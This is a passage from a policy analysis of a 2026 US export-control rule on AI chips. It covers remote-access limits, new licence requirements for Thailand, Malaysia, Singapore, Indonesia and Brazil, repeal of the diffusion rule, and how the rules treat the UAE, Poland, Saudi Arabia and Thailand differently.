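A Chinese customer might try to stay under the limit by renting from several places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies both to a single data centre and to "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unit. The customer might still be able to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. It could use those chips to serve finished models to its own customers, but they would be poorly suited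 to training a large model, because training one usually requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

The licence requirement also applies if the customers change after the chips have arrived. A data centre that buys chips for local hospitals and later leases them to a Chinese company must then get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

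One exemption covers systems that recommend products or posts. ByteDance could keep using Malaysian data centres to choose videos for TikTok, but could not use them freely to train large general-purpose models. Because the same chips can do both, someone would have to check which it was doing.

These terms also apply in allied countries. A cloud company in Warsaw or Osaka must now find out who owns its customers, directly or indirectly, before it rents out more than a few hundred GB300s. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower place in the export control system. The November rule gives the United States a say in who may use a European company's computers, though it would be an exaggeration to call such data centres American enclaves, as Fudan University's analysts did in March.

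The rule also settles whether Chinese companies can train models in Emirati data centres, a question left open in May 2025. In July BIS specified that a place on the UAE list does not override controls on how goods are used, including the remote-access control. G42 may import chips without a licence, but it needs one to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company.

### Licences for Thailand and four others

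Under the second part of the November rule, which covers ordinary purchases, BIS now requires a licence for AI chips going to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, which it judges to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Amazon can therefore bring chips into Bangkok without a licence, while a Thai bank, university or ministry must apply for one. The chairman of the Federation of Thai Industries correctly expected new controls to spare Amazon, but the rule gives the federation's Thai members a reason to rent chips from Amazon instead of buying their own.

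A third part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in countries under the licence requirement to use foreign factories. When such a designer orders an advanced processor, the manufacturer and the packaging company must assume it is a controlled AI chip, and BIS has reduced the ways to prove otherwise. The stricter checks would make it harder to order chips from TSMC indirectly, as Huawei did.

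None of the five could rely on an earlier connection to the United States:

- Thailand is a treaty ally. It is now the only one, on the usual count, whose companies need US permission to import the most powerful AI chips.
- Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology, and BIS filed the rule the next day.
- Malaysia had introduced its own permit for exports of American AI chips in 2025, at a time when Washington was considering restrictions on the country.
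- Brazil belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, two more regimes than the UAE.
- Indonesia, like the other four, had faced no licence requirement for these chips while BIS was declining to enforce the diffusion rule.

Singapore's government responded by reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). All five governments and any affected company have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS comments. BIS can change the terms later because it issued the measure as an interim final rule. It issued the diffusion rule the same way, but this time the restrictions applied almost at once.

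### The end of the worldwide requirement

For most allies, the November rule mattered mainly because it repealed the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement. That requirement had stayed in the regulations, so a Polish buyer could import H100s freely only as long as BIS chose not to enforce it, a policy BIS could have changed with a press release.

BIS has removed the worldwide licence requirement and most of the rest of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. It restored the older licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended it to the five new countries. The text of the regulations therefore allows Poland to buy the chips without a licence for the first time in almost two years. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so it can still require a licence for chips that go from Taiwan to Warsaw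 without passing through the United States.

The July and November rules leave four of the countries in this history with quite different rights:

| | Thailand | Poland | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with the US | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| In Country Group A:5 | No | Yes | No (D:4) | Yes, with special limits |
| Licence for government buyers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Licence for local companies | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 |
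| Licence for American companies | No, if the exporter reports | No | Yes | No for eight named companies, yes for others |

Poland has the best terms, and it got them without promising to fund American data centres. The UAE's A:5 status gives an ordinary Emirati company much less than Poland's gives a Polish one. But the UAE's armed forces can import any number of AI chips without a licence, while the armed forces of Thailand, whose defence treaty with the US dates from 1954, cannot.

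Saudi Arabia's position has changed least. Humain still needs a licence for each purchase, as it would have in 2023, although the United States has become more willing to grant one. An American company also needs permission to take the chips to Riyadh, whereas it could take them to Bangkok without permission.

### Military help, investment or diversion risk?

Diversion risk best explains which countries lost out. Megaspeed was based in Singapore, and US officials had suspected for more than a year that smugglers were using Malaysia. Diversion risk could also explain the exemption for American companies, if BIS trusts them more than local ones to know their customers. The case against Thailand is harder to judge, because the 2025 reports on smuggling included no example there. The rule may also have had a commercial motive, since it favours American-run data centres in these five countries,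 and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had wanted such data centres for allies in 2025.

The risk of diversion explains much less about the UAE's promotion. The UAE is a trading hub outside every export control regime, and BIS said smugglers might use it. BIS had enough doubts about Emirati buyers to keep most of them under licence. Those doubts shaped the approved list, but they are no reason to put the country in A:5.

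Military help explains the timing of the promotion, which came less than five months after the war began. Much of the promotion's value also lies in drones, satellites and other military goods. But if fighting Iran were enough to join A:5, Israel would have had the strongest claim. Israel had less to gain because its buyers already needed no licence for AI chips, but in A:6 it has fewer privileges for other goods than A:5 countries do. The war also cannot explain why the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025, before the fighting began.

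Investment could explain which companies were approved. G42, OpenAI and Oracle were partners in Stargate UAE, and BIS tied their access to the May 2025 agreement, which included matching investment. But Saudi Arabia had pledged almost $1 trillion and remained in D:4, so the size of a pledge did not decide the outcome. The UAE, unlike Saudi Arabia, had promised to match each data centre at home with one in the United States, and in 2025 it had presented plans to begin doing so.

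The most likely explanation is that the UAE needed both its investment and the war. Investment had already brought it chips under licence, and the war made it easier for the administration to treat the country as a close partner and drop the licences. Because only one country was promoted, it is impossible to measure how much each contributed. Countries that were already free to buy chips needed neither. Thailand lost its access because BIS considered it a diversion risk, while Poland and Japan, which BIS did not consider a risk, kept theirs.

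The April 2027 deadline should give better evidence about the UAE. If G42 becomes an American company in more than name, the July exemption will look like a step towards bringing its chips under US control. If G42 remains Emirati and BIS renews the approval anyway, the requirement will look like a formality, and the UAE's investments and promises by then will be a more plausible reason for the renewal.
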